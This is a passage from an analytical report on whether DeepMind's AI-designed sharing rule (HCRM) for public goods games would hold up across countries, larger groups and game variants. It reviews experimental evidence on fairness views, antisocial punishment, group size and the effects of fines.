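Almås and colleagues distinguish three views of fairness. Egalitarians think inequality unfair whether it comes from luck or performance. Meritocrats accept inequality due to performance but not luck, and libertarians accept both. Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers could not classify individuals. Instead they estimated the share of each type by comparing groups. If *m* is the share of a country's people who accept inequality in the merit group and *l* the share who accept it in the luck group, then

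egalitarians = 1 − *m*, meritocrats = *m* − *l*, libertarians = *l*.

For example, if 80% of people in a country accept inequality due to merit and 30% accept inequality due to luck, then 20% are egalitarians, 50% are meritocrats and 30% are libertarians. This assumes that everyone who accepts inequality due to luck also accepts inequality due to merit.

In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues also write the three views as formulas. Suppose that person *i* produces *a*ᵢ units and sells them at a price *p*ᵢ, which is a matter of luck. Two people earn *X* in total. The fair income for person 1 is then

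- *X*/2 for an egalitarian,
- *X* × *a*₁/(*a*₁ + *a*₂) for a meritocrat, and
- *X* × *a*₁*p*₁/(*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂) for a libertarian.

The same formulas work for the public goods game. A player chooses what fraction *ρ* of the endowment to contribute, which replaces *a*, and the computer assigns the endowment *e*, which replaces *p*. The player therefore contributes *c* = *ρe* coins. With four players, the fair share of the fund is a quarter for an egalitarian, *ρ*/*P* for a meritocrat and *c*/*C* for a libertarian. These are the strict egalitarian, liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules that Koster and colleagues compared.

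A rule that rewards contribution relative to endowment therefore fits the meritocrats' view of fairness, and its appeal should depend on how many meritocrats a country has. Across the 60 countries, the share of meritocrats correlates at 0.62 with the logarithm of national income per person. The share is substantial in Norway and the USA but quite small in China, India and many other low- and middle-income countries. HCRM is harsher on low contributors than the meritocratic formula is, and even meritocrats might object to that.

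The earlier example, in which the head player pays in 5 of 10 coins and the tail players all 4 of theirs, shows how the three types might vote. A libertarian thinks the head player should receive 8.0 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule pays only 3.9, so a libertarian would prefer even equal sharing, which pays 6.8. An egalitarian who looks at what everyone has at the end of the round would side with the meritocrats against the libertarian rule, because the head player ends 1.1 coins ahead of each tail player under the liberal egalitarian rule and 6.6 coins ahead under the libertarian one. In a vote between these two rules based only on fairness, the libertarian rule would win if more than half of the voters were libertarians, as is the case in China and India by the definition above.

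But the players in DeepMind's game had money at stake, unlike the spectators, and mostly voted for the rule that paid them more. Three of the four players are tail players in China, as in Britain. Suppose that people who vote by their own payout split 60 to 40 for HCRM over the libertarian rule in every country, roughly as DeepMind's players did. Suppose also that in one country, 60% of those who vote based on fairness are libertarians and vote against HCRM. HCRM would still win there as long as fewer than half of the voters voted based on fairness. A rule could therefore win the game's vote in a country where most people consider it unfair.

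### How firm the national differences are

The answers from China and India may not mean quite what they seem to. Bertil Tungodden, one of the study's authors, said in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in different countries understand the word "luck" differently, and that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who believes this may not see the result of a lottery as arbitrary. Some spectators may also have left the money alone because they were reluctant to interfere with strangers' pay.

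However, the difference appears early in life. In a follow-up experiment, Tungodden and colleagues had adults divide rewards between children, and also studied the children's own views. Tungodden reports that Chinese five-year-olds accepted inequality due to luck almost as readily as Chinese adults, while Norwegian children hardly accepted it at all. In the 60-country study, adult spectators who left less inequality were also more likely to want their government to redistribute income.

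Most of the disagreement is still between people in the same country. The standard errors in the 2020 presentation imply that individual choices had a standard deviation of about 0.42. If the 60 national averages were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, a wide range on a scale from 0 to 1, differences between countries would account for only about a sixth of the variation. This estimate is rough, but the conclusion would hold even if the spread were much narrower or somewhat wider. A small national difference could still reverse a close vote.

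People who share a view of fairness may also disagree about the facts. Folkestad (2026) explains in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* that two people can both want rewards to follow effort and still differ widely over how much inequality to accept. Meritocrats want to redistribute the money of the rich if they think it came from luck, but not if they think it came from work. Almås and colleagues found that people in richer countries were more likely to attribute inequality to background factors, such as family opportunities. People in poorer countries could therefore share the principle behind a rule like HCRM but reject the rule because they see large endowments as earned.

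### Retraining on local data

One response is to train a new mechanism in each country. This would be affordable, judging by what HCMD-zero cost, and would deal with much of the difference in behaviour. Virtual players trained on Moroccan games would start with lower contributions and respond less to one another, and the AI system would search for a rule that works with such players. The rule's threshold might start lower, for instance, so that cautious players are not punished before they have learned that contributing pays.

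Local data would help less with differences in fairness. In the original method, the virtual players' votes depend only on their own payouts, so the researchers would have to replace that formula as well as its numbers. HCMD-zero learns from real votes, but these also depend mostly on the voter's own payout. If most tail players voted for a rule that most of the country thought unfair, the AI system would receive the same votes as in a country where people approved of the rule. To distinguish these cases, researchers could ask people with no stake in the game to choose between the rules, as Almås and colleagues did with their spectators. They would also need to let some players earn their endowments, and to recruit a cross-section of the country instead of students or crowdworkers.

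More data from the same game would not show how much people trust whoever administers the rule. Weber and colleagues think players' expectations of strangers come from everyday life. In the World Values Survey, 5% of people in the UK and 20% in Morocco said that most people try to take advantage of them, and across 57 countries, people trusted one another more where government was more effective. In the game, a computer calculates every payout correctly and always pays. A mechanism trained on Moroccan players would therefore be fitted to how Moroccans behave when they can rely on the payer, but they may treat a tax office quite differently.

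## Punishing free riders and punishing cooperators

DeepMind's players could respond to a free rider only by changing their own contributions. People in most real groups can also complain, gossip or refuse to help, and a rule for sharing wealth would have to work among people who do these things. Economists study such behaviour using games with peer punishment, in which a player can pay to reduce another player's earnings.

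### How fines change the game

In the usual version, each round of the public goods game has a second stage in which the players see what everyone contributed and can buy deduction points against one another. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

If each player has 20 tokens and each contributed token returns 0.4 to each player, a player who keeps everything earns 20 × 0.6 = 12 tokens more than one who contributes everything. If each of the other three spends 2 tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute. The whole group gains when a free rider starts contributing, but only the punishers pay, so punishing is itself a social dilemma.

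In the early 2000s, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter popularized the finding that people will pay to punish free riders. Guala (2012) recounts in *Reciprocity* that many of their participants did so, and that the threat of punishment raised contributions to high levels. This happened both in groups that stayed together and in groups whose members changed every round. *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation* (2009) calls people who cooperate and punish without expecting any future gain "strong reciprocators".

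The threat works only if the fines fall mainly on free riders. If a free rider receives *f* deduction points and a full contributor receives *g*, contributing everything pays only when

3(*f* − *g*) > 12,

so the free rider must receive over four points more than the contributor. Each point spent on a contributor cancels one spent on a free rider.

### Sixteen groups of students

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran this game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The students played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds with fines and ten without. Each had 20 tokens a round, could assign up to 10 deduction points to each of the others, and never learned who had punished them. The group size and the return of 0.4 match DeepMind's game under equal sharing, so the rounds without fines closely resemble those DeepMind's players began with.

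The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens, with cities ordered from least to most antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment means fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

| City | Without fines | With fines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
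| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Without fines, average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens and fell over time almost everywhere. With fines, they held steady or rose, but at levels from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston. Fines raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of these, and made no significant difference in the other five.

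A city's contributions without fines only weakly predict its contributions with them. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.3. Students in Muscat contributed more than students in Nottingham when nobody could punish, and much less when everybody could. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) later also concluded that cultural background substantially influences cooperation, particularly when players can punish.

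The cities differed only slightly in how severely students punished free riders, but much more in antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne, whereas students in some other cities punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. In cities with more antisocial punishment, punishment did less to raise free riders' contributions. Herrmann and colleagues estimated how much below-average contributors raised their contributions for each deduction point they received. Across the 16 cities, the correlation between this response and antisocial punishment was −0.87.

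The same pattern appears among groups. In groups where average antisocial punishment was one point higher, members contributed about 2.2 tokens less, or 1.3 tokens less when the researchers allowed for differences between cities.

Fines can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because each deduction point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. In Boston, fines raised contributions by 8.7 tokens, which created 8.7 × 0.6 = 5.2 tokens per player per round, enough to cover 1.3 deduction points per player. In Samara, the increase created only 1.2 tokens, so more than 0.3 deduction points per player left the group poorer than it would have been without fines.

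### Punishment outside universities

Students might punish differently from other people. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including herders in Kenya, foragers in Tanzania, city dwellers in Ghana and Americans in Missouri. The stake in each game was a day's local wage.

In the ultimatum game, people in every society refused more often as offers fell from half of the money towards nothing. Overall, 56.5% of people refused an offer of 10%, but in five of the societies fewer than 15% did.

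In another game, an observer watched one player divide money with another and could pay to punish the divider. If the stake is $100, the observer has $50 and can spend $10 to take $30 from the divider. Two thirds of observers were willing to pay to punish someone who gave nothing. The proportion ranged from about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

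Some people also refused generous offers. In six of the 14 non-student populations, refusals became more common as offers rose above half, and in two of them around half or more of the people refused an offer of the entire sum. This resembles antisocial punishment because it penalises someone for giving too much.

Populations that punished more were also more generous when the recipient had no power to refuse. Henrich and colleagues see this as support for the theory that punishment and altruism evolved together. They warn that the same institution may work quite differently in different populations. However, the games were single encounters over how to divide a sum, so they don't show what repeated punishment does to a common fund.

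### Why people punish cooperators

Revenge is the most obvious explanation. Free riders who have been fined may guess that high contributors did it and punish them in return. Herrmann and colleagues found that students who received more punishment in one round imposed more antisocial punishment in the next, and the effect was clear in seven of the 16 cities. But *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (2015) points out that precisely targeted revenge is impossible when punishers are anonymous, as they were in this experiment.

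Social norms may explain why the cities differ. Herrmann and colleagues found that where World Values Survey respondents more strongly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, students punished free riders harder and cooperators less. Antisocial punishment was also lower in countries with a stronger rule of law. But the 16 cities lie in only 15 countries, which differ in many ways, and antisocial punishment was also related to other measures, including how individualistic a society is. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of the rule of law from the effects of other things that tend to accompany it.

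It is also unclear whether antisocial punishment lowers cooperation or low cooperation encourages antisocial punishment. In cities where students contributed less in the first round with fines, before anyone had been fined, they later spent more on antisocial punishment. Being fined cannot have caused those low first contributions, although students may have expected to be fined for contributing more.

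Another explanation is conformity. If people punish whatever is unusual, they will punish cooperators where most people free ride. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested this, with 544 and 495 participants. Each participant played a series of prisoner's dilemmas against computer-controlled partners, 60% of whom cooperated in one condition and 40% in the other. If conformity explained this punishment, defectors would punish cooperators more when cooperation was rare, but they did so more when it was common.

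Philippsen and colleagues suggest that defectors may resent being made to look bad by cooperators, especially when most people cooperate. Their result counts against conformity as the main motive for punishing cooperators in two-person encounters. It is less decisive for groups, and as they acknowledge, most of the evidence for conformity comes from public goods games, which are played in groups.

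Punishment may also turn antisocial when its effects are unpredictable. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) had 320 people from 41 countries play online in groups of four with 10 coins each. In the control condition, every coin spent on punishment removed 3 coins from the target. In the noisiest condition, it removed a random amount between 0 and 6, averaging 3.

| | Fixed fines | Noisiest fines |
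|---|---|---|
| Players contributing at least 8 coins on average | 62% | 31% |
| Coins spent per round on antisocial punishment | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Average earnings per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |

The noise did not favour or disfavour anyone on average, but it cost the players almost half their earnings. Salahshour and colleagues think that arbitrary fines may seem unfair and provoke spite, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Their result suggests one reason antisocial punishment is more common where the rule of law is weak. People there may be used to sanctions that have little to do with what they did.

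Finally, people may punish to get ahead of others. A player who spends 1 token to take 3 from someone else gains 2 tokens relative to that person. The review *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) reports that antisocial punishment becomes extremely rare when each token spent removes only one, which leaves the gap between punisher and target unchanged. This is hard to explain by revenge alone, because an angry player could still make the target lose tokens.

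In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016) looked for the same motive in an online game. One player could take 20 cents from another, who could then pay 10 cents to reduce the first player's money by 30 cents. The game then ended, so the first player could not retaliate. The researchers varied the starting amounts so that only some thieves ended up richer than their victims, and compared 962 potential punishers in the USA with 176 in India.

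| Share who punished | USA | India |
|---|---|---|
| Partner stole but did not end up richer | 11% | 19% |
| Partner stole and ended up richer | 27% | 50% |

When nobody ended up behind, the Indian players punished thieves and innocent partners at similar rates, while the Americans rarely punished innocent partners. In an earlier data set that Bone and colleagues reanalysed, 16% of Indian players and 3% of American players punished a partner who had taken nothing. No one had punished these players before, so they were not retaliating, and the researchers think some were competing for status. The Americans punished thieves even when they were still ahead of them, which looks more like revenge for the theft.

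The Indian sample is small once divided among the conditions, and crowdworkers may differ from other people in both countries. Still, revenge and competition for rank each explain something the other does not. The type of game also matters. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found in Spain that antisocial punishment was rare when a group's success depended on its lowest contribution.

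### Guala's objection

Guala accepts a narrow reading of the experiments, in which they measure how people feel about free riders by letting participants pay to fine them. He finds little support for the wide reading, in which the experiments reproduce in the laboratory what sustains cooperation outside it.

Studies with herders and foragers do not settle the matter, because the researchers had them play an artificial game. Guala argues there is no evidence that the small egalitarian societies anthropologists study enforce cooperation through costly punishment. People there do sanction one another, but doing so need not be much of a burden on the person who imposes the sanction. According to the historical studies he reviews, communities usually solve social dilemmas through institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who punish.

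Some critics go further and argue that players punish only because they bring habits from long relationships into a short game. Guala rejects this objection. People adjust their behaviour when they know they will meet again, and in one experiment the rate of punishment rose over as many as 50 rounds.

The Turkana, semi-nomadic herders in Kenya, are a possible counterexample to Guala's main claim. Men there beat members of their own age group who show cowardice in raids or refuse to join them. Raihani and Bshary caution that nobody has compared this with a situation where punishment was impossible, and that men may join raids for their own gain. The Turkana also reach a consensus before they punish and disapprove of people who act alone, which is closer to the institutions he describes than to anonymous fines.

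Raihani and Bshary agree that the kind of punishment seen in laboratories is rare elsewhere, but they argue that the wish to punish is common. People satisfy it more easily by mocking, gossiping about or avoiding the offender. These milder sanctions can also fall on generous people. Among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, for example, people use ridicule to humble anyone who acts like a big shot. So even if Guala is right about costly fines, a designer cannot assume that contributors outside the laboratory will go unpunished.

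### When a rule does the punishing

HCRM also penalises free riders, but by formula. No player pays to impose the penalty or chooses who receives it, and nobody can retaliate with a fine. The low contributions in Athens and Riyadh when students could fine one another therefore do not predict how HCRM would do there.

The rounds without fines are a better guide, though they show behaviour only under equal sharing. In 11 of the 16 cities, people contributed on average less than half of their endowment, and below roughly that level HCRM pays almost nothing. Those cities included Boston and Nottingham, yet HCRM won its votes among people recruited in the USA and the UK. Low contributions under equal sharing therefore don't by themselves suggest that HCRM would fail in another country.

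Evidence on central sanctions gives HCRM only partial support. Raihani and Bshary report that people given the choice would rather pay taxes for central punishment than punish one another, and that once it exists they spend less on fining each other, which raises earnings. However, a meta-analysis they cite found that central punishment promoted cooperation less than peer punishment did. A central rule can leave a group richer even if it raises contributions less, because people waste less money on feuds.

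How people respond also depends on who punishes. In an experiment in Uganda, participants were more than twice as likely to increase their cooperation after punishment by a monitor they had elected as after punishment by one chosen at random. In Liberia, punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee and did not profit from the fines. An algorithm is not competing with the players, which should help, but people may still suspect whoever owns or runs it. Raihani and Bshary say that explanations also help, but DeepMind's players received none. A player who cannot see why a payout was low may mistake a consistent rule for an arbitrary one, and Salahshour and colleagues' results suggest that this could damage cooperation.

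Players who resent the rule can still make the whole group poorer by contributing less, as head players did under the mechanism trained on rational players. Outside the game, people could also retaliate against one another, and this type of rule may give them a reason to. One example uses the liberal egalitarian rule, which HCRM broadly follows, with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The head player contributes 5 coins, two tail players contribute 4 each, and the third tail player raises their contribution from 2 coins to 4.

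| | Third tail player pays in 2 | Third tail player pays in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Head player receives | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| Each of the other two tail players receives | 8.00 | 7.77 |
| Third tail player receives | 4.00 | 7.77 |

Under equal sharing, the extra 2 coins would have earned every other player 0.8 coins. Here they lower everyone else's payout, because the third tail player's share grows faster than the fund. Colleagues or neighbours under such a rule might resent a person who contributes that much, and in a place like Athens or Muscat they might be more willing to act on that resentment. DeepMind's experiments could not detect this, since players had no way to punish one another. Researchers could test for it by letting players fine one another after HCRM has paid them, and running the experiment in cities at both ends of Herrmann and colleagues' list.

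## What changes with more players and different rules

DeepMind tested HCRM in groups of four, while a tax system covers millions of people. Adding players changes what each one earns by contributing, and the size of that change depends on the sharing rule. Other features of the game may matter too, such as its length and whether players can talk.

### What a coin returns in a larger group

Under equal sharing with a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes one coin gets back 1.6 divided by the number of players. That is 0.4 coins in a group of 4, 0.04 in a group of 40 and 0.0016 in a group of 1,000. The net cost of contributing a coin therefore rises from 0.6 coins to 0.96 and then to almost 1, so adding players beyond 40 hardly makes free riding more tempting.

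Under the libertarian rule, a coin returns 1.6 coins to its owner in a group of any size, because the payout does not depend on anyone else.

The liberal egalitarian rule is more complicated. A player with endowment *e* who contributes the fraction *ρ* receives 1.6 × *C* × *ρ*/*P*, where *C* is the sum of all contributions and *P* the sum of all fractions. In a large group, one person's choice hardly changes *C* or *P*. Paying in one more coin raises *ρ* by 1/*e*, so it raises the payout by

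1.6 × (*C*/*P*) × (1/*e*) = 1.6 × *m*/*e*, where *m* = *C*/*P*.

Here *m* is the average endowment, weighted by the fraction each person contributes. Anyone whose endowment is more than 1.6 times *m* loses money by contributing.

Suppose a quarter of a large population has 10 coins each and the rest have 4. If everyone pays in everything, *m* is 5.5 and the limit is 8.8 coins. A poorer person then gets back 2.2 coins for each coin paid in, while a richer person gets back 0.88, so the richer people do better by keeping their money. Once they all do, *m* falls to 4, and a richer person would get back only 0.64 for each coin paid in.

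When players have many different levels of income, withdrawal by the richest can lead poorer players to withdraw too. The next table assumes that endowments are spread evenly from 10 to 100 coins, and that people pay in everything when that is profitable and nothing otherwise.

| | Endowments of those contributing | *m* | Limit above which contributing loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 to 100 | 55 | 88 |
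| After the first withdrawals | 10 to 88 | 49 | 78.4 |
| After the second | 10 to 78.4 | 44.2 | 70.7 |
| When nobody else wants to leave | 10 to 40 | 25 | 40 |

By the end, only a third of the people still contribute, and they hold about 15% of the money. Real people are less calculating than this, and many contribute even when it costs them. But the example shows that a rule that looks mildly redistributive among four players can lose most of its tax base in a population with a wide range of incomes.

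The rule also gives the strongest incentive to the people whose contributions help others least. In the population with 10 and 4 coins, each coin a poorer person contributes creates 1.6 coins but returns 2.2 to that person, so everyone else loses 0.6 in total. Each coin a richer person contributes returns 0.88 to that person and leaves 0.72 for the others.

HCRM broadly follows this rule, but it sets payouts for only four players, and in DeepMind's tests at least three of them had equal endowments. To apply it to a country, its designers would need a version that works for any number of people and any mix of incomes, and they would have to decide whom to compare each person with. Dividing the country into groups of four would not work, because the same contribution could earn about twice as much in a richer group. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, someone who pays in 5 of 10 coins receives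 3.9 if the other three have 4 coins each and pay in everything, but 8.0 if the others have 10 each and pay in everything.

The designers would also need to know everyone's endowment. The computer assigns endowments in the game, but people can hide income from a government. Someone who hides 5 of 10 coins and pays in the other 5 appears to have contributed everything. The designers would also need virtual players that imitate people in large groups, but DeepMind's records all come from groups of four.

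Group size also changes the incentives in the vote. In DeepMind's lottery, a vote for a rule that paid 4 more coins was worth 1 coin. In a group of 1,000, the same vote would be worth 0.004 coins. People who thought the more profitable rule was unfair would then lose almost nothing by voting against it, so fairness might count for more in a large electorate than it did among four players. Voters would also have less reason to find out how the rules work.

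### Experiments with large groups

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are worse than small ones at providing things that benefit everyone, because each person's contribution is too small to notice. Experiments only partly support him. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) reports that researchers still disagree about whether cooperation is easier in small, medium-sized or large groups.

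Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers hold constant as the group grows. Keeping the multiplier the same lowers each player's return from a coin, so researchers who want to keep that return the same have to raise the multiplier. With a return of 0.3, for example, a coin becomes 1.2 coins in a group of 4 and 30 coins in a group of 100.

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10. The larger groups did worse when the return fell with size, but not when it stayed the same. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. Because the researchers' laboratories could not seat that many people, they ran most of the games over several weeks. Students logged in every few days and could earn up to 3 points towards their course grade instead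 of cash.

When each coin contributed to the group returned 0.3 to every player, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their money than groups of 4 and 10. When it returned 0.75, group size made no difference. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed more than the groups that played for course credit.

With a constant return, the larger groups had a much easier problem to solve, so this result is weaker evidence against Olson than it looks. At a return of 0.3, once four people contribute, they each end up with more than if nobody had. Four people is everyone in a group of 4, but only 4% of a group of 100. With a constant multiplier of 1.6, at least 62.5% of the group has to contribute, which is 3 people out of 4 or 625 out of 1,000.

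Isaac and colleagues also tried groups of 40 with a return of only 0.03, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.2. Contributions fell substantially over the ten rounds. In the one such group that played for cash, they had fallen to about 5% by the fifth round and to zero by the last.

Many students missed rounds, and the computer recorded a contribution of zero for them. In groups of 100, 35% to 45% of decisions in the later rounds were these automatic zeros, and contributions averaged 30% to 40% of the group's money. If 40% of players were absent and the average was 35%, those who did decide contributed about 58% of their money. A rule for a whole society would also have to deal with people who do nothing, and HCRM's results offer no guidance on this because DeepMind excluded games with missing data.

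The participants in these studies were students. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 people from the general population to play online in groups of 10, 40 and 100, also with a return of 0.3. They found that groups ten times as large were 10% more efficient. The difference developed during the game and arose because contributors gave more.

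The best evidence on what happens when the return falls comes from Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*. They connected four German university laboratories over the internet so that up to 100 students could play at once for cash. A silent video link showed the students that the other players were real. In total, 5,160 students took part. For each combination of group size and return, eight groups played ten rounds under equal sharing. The table arranges most of the results by multiplier, which is the return times the number of players.

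| Multiplier | Players | Return per coin | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 0.06 | 12.0% |
| 1.2 | 30 | 0.04 | 10.3% |
| 1.2 | 60 | 0.02 | 11.1% |
| 1.6 | 40 | 0.04 | 15.5% |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 | 26.9% |
| 2.0 | 100 | 0.02 | 13.4% |
| 2.4 | 40 | 0.06 | 19.0% |
| 2.4 | 60 | 0.04 | 20.2% |
| 3.6 | 30 | 0.12 | 25.6% |
| 3.6 | 60 | 0.06 | 26.0% |
| 4.0 | 100 | 0.04 | 22.8% |

Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong, since groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 did not contribute significantly less than groups of 8 with a return of 0.25, but the multiplier in those groups of 100 was twice as high. With a multiplier of 2, groups of 100 contributed half as much as groups of 8. Between 20 and 60 players, group size made hardly any difference at a given multiplier. Large groups therefore cooperate to some extent, but moving from a handful of players to a hundred can reduce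 cooperation considerably if the multiplier stays the same.

The groups of 40 with a multiplier of 1.6 come closest to a larger version of DeepMind's game under equal sharing. They contributed 34.8% of their money in the first round and 5.2% in the last. In the Swiss groups of four with the same multiplier, contributions fell from 49% to 18%, although that study also differed in other ways.

Weimann and colleagues explain their results using the gap between the return and 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of players. If the return is exactly 1/*N*, the group gains nothing from contributions. They suggest that a larger gap makes it more obvious to players that everyone benefits if all contribute. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 and groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 have the same gap, 0.01, and they contributed similar amounts (13.4% and 12.0%). A curve that uses only this gap fitted the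 data best in eight of their twelve comparisons.

With a constant multiplier *k*, the gap is (*k* − 1)/*N*, so it shrinks as the group grows. For *k* = 1.6, it is 0.15 with 4 players, 0.015 with 40 and 0.0006 with 1,000. One of the paper's fitted curves then gives an average contribution of about 9% in a group of 1,000. That group is far larger than any the researchers tested, but the estimate suggests that contributions may level off instead of disappearing.

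*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (2019) is the only one of these studies to reach that size. Up to 1,000 people played together online, making one decision a day. Behaviour in these very large groups was qualitatively similar to that in smaller ones.

These results suggest that HCRM's advantage over equal sharing would grow with group size. In larger groups, equal sharing gives each person less reason to contribute, while a rule that pays people for their own contributions keeps its incentive, at least for those who are not too rich. The results are little help in comparing HCRM with its closer rival, the liberal egalitarian rule, because Isaac and colleagues and Weimann and colleagues used only equal sharing and held no votes.

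Testing HCRM in a group of 100 might cost around $1,200, based on the roughly $12 a player that Arechar and colleagues spent online. Dropout would be a harder problem than cost. If 18% of players left, as in their experiment, almost every group of 100 would lose somebody, and the researchers could no longer exclude incomplete games as DeepMind did.

### An experiment that varied fourteen features

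More than 2,500 papers examine punishment in public goods games, and their findings conflict on whether it makes groups better off. Most researchers change one feature of the game at a time, so they cannot tell how the features interact. Alsobay and colleagues varied fourteen features at once in a study published in *Science* in April 2026.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of players | 2 to 20 |
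| Number of rounds | 1 to 30 |
| Return per coin | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where the coins start | With the player, or in the common fund |
| Chat | Available or not |
| Others' earnings | Visible or hidden |
| Names of those who fine or reward | Visible or hidden |
| Length of the game | Known or unknown |
| Fines | Allowed or not |
| Cost of each fine or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
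| Loss to the target for each coin spent on a fine | 1 to 4 coins |
| Rewards | Allowed or not |
| Gain to the target for each coin spent on a reward | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

The experiment had two waves. In the first, 3,618 people played 335 games. The researchers chose settings that covered the possible combinations as evenly as they could, and ran each once with fines and once without. In the second wave, 3,482 people played 417 games. The researchers picked 20 new settings at random, announced them in advance, and had eight to twelve groups play each version. The second wave covers far fewer settings than the first but gives more precise results for each.

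| | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Share contributed, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Share contributed, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings score, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings score, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The earnings score, in which 1 means full cooperation, accounts for the cost of fines. On average, fines raised contributions but lowered earnings by 11% in the first wave and 5.5% in the second. The second drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

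The averages hide large differences between settings. In the headline result, the effect of fines ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain. The 44% loss appeared in both waves, but the 43% gain appeared only in the first. Each setting in the first wave had just one game with fines and one without, so the researchers had to combine similar settings into 20 clusters. In the more precise second wave, the largest gain was 29%.

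Even these figures probably exaggerate how much the effect of fines varies between settings. The researchers estimate that real differences between settings account for a little over a third of the variation in the measured effects, and chance accounts for the rest. Chance probably made the best of the 20 results look better than it should and the worst look worse. Still, fines clearly work better in some settings than in others.

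### What made fines work better or worse

To find out which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict the second. They then shuffled one feature's values across the second-wave settings and measured how much worse the predictions became.

Shuffling whether players could chat increased the error by 60%, more than three times as much as shuffling any other feature. The next largest increases came from shuffling whether the coins started with the player or in the common fund (18%), the length of the game (11.5%), and whether rewards were available (4.6%). Fines worked better when players could talk, perhaps because they could agree on what they expected of one another before anyone was fined.

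The effects of several of these features depended on other features. Longer games made fines more useful only if the players could talk. Starting the coins in the fund helped when players could withdraw any amount, but did harm when they had to leave or take everything. Earlier researchers had closely studied how much harm a fine did for each coin spent on it, but this hardly mattered for the predictions. The researchers do not single out group size as important either, but they tested groups of at most 20, and looked only at how group size influenced fines.

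One group of 15 used the chat to agree to spend all their coins on rewarding one another every round. The group scored 27, on a scale where full cooperation in the common fund scores 1, and the researchers excluded it as an outlier. DeepMind's players had no chat and could not pay one another, so nobody knows what agreements people might make under HCRM if they could.

Alsobay and colleagues also compared their model's predictions with people's. They showed 53 academics and 500 online workers the 20 settings from the second wave, along with how well groups had done without fines, and asked them to predict how well groups did with fines. The model explained 53% of the variation, measured against a guess that every setting would match the first-wave average. The academics' average forecast explained 2%, and the online workers' explained 5%.

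None of the 553 forecasters beat the model, although the best online worker came very close. The model's lead over the academics' average forecast is uncertain, because there were only 20 settings to predict and the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Only six of the academics were invited for their publications on public goods games. Still, the academics did no better than the online workers, so general expertise in social science evidently helped very little.

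### A sharing rule tested in one setting

DeepMind varied the endowments but not the number of players, the number of rounds or the multiplier, and its players could not chat or fine one another. If each of fourteen features of the game had only two possible values, there would be 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different games, and DeepMind's evidence covers a handful of them.

Fines raised earnings by 29% in one setting and lowered them by 44% in another, so someone who had tested them in only one of these settings would have misjudged their effect in the other. Recruiting more players for the same game would not have revealed the mistake.

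HCRM may be less fragile than fines in one respect. Fines destroy coins, but HCRM pays out the whole fund, so a group's total earnings rise whenever contributions do. If HCRM reliably raises contributions, as fines did on average in both waves, it should reliably make groups richer.

However, the case for HCRM depends on votes, and DeepMind's own data show that changing one feature of the game can change how people vote. HCRM easily beat the liberal egalitarian rule when endowments were equal but lost to it in the most unequal groups. Nobody has checked whether adding chat or making the game longer would have a similar effect.

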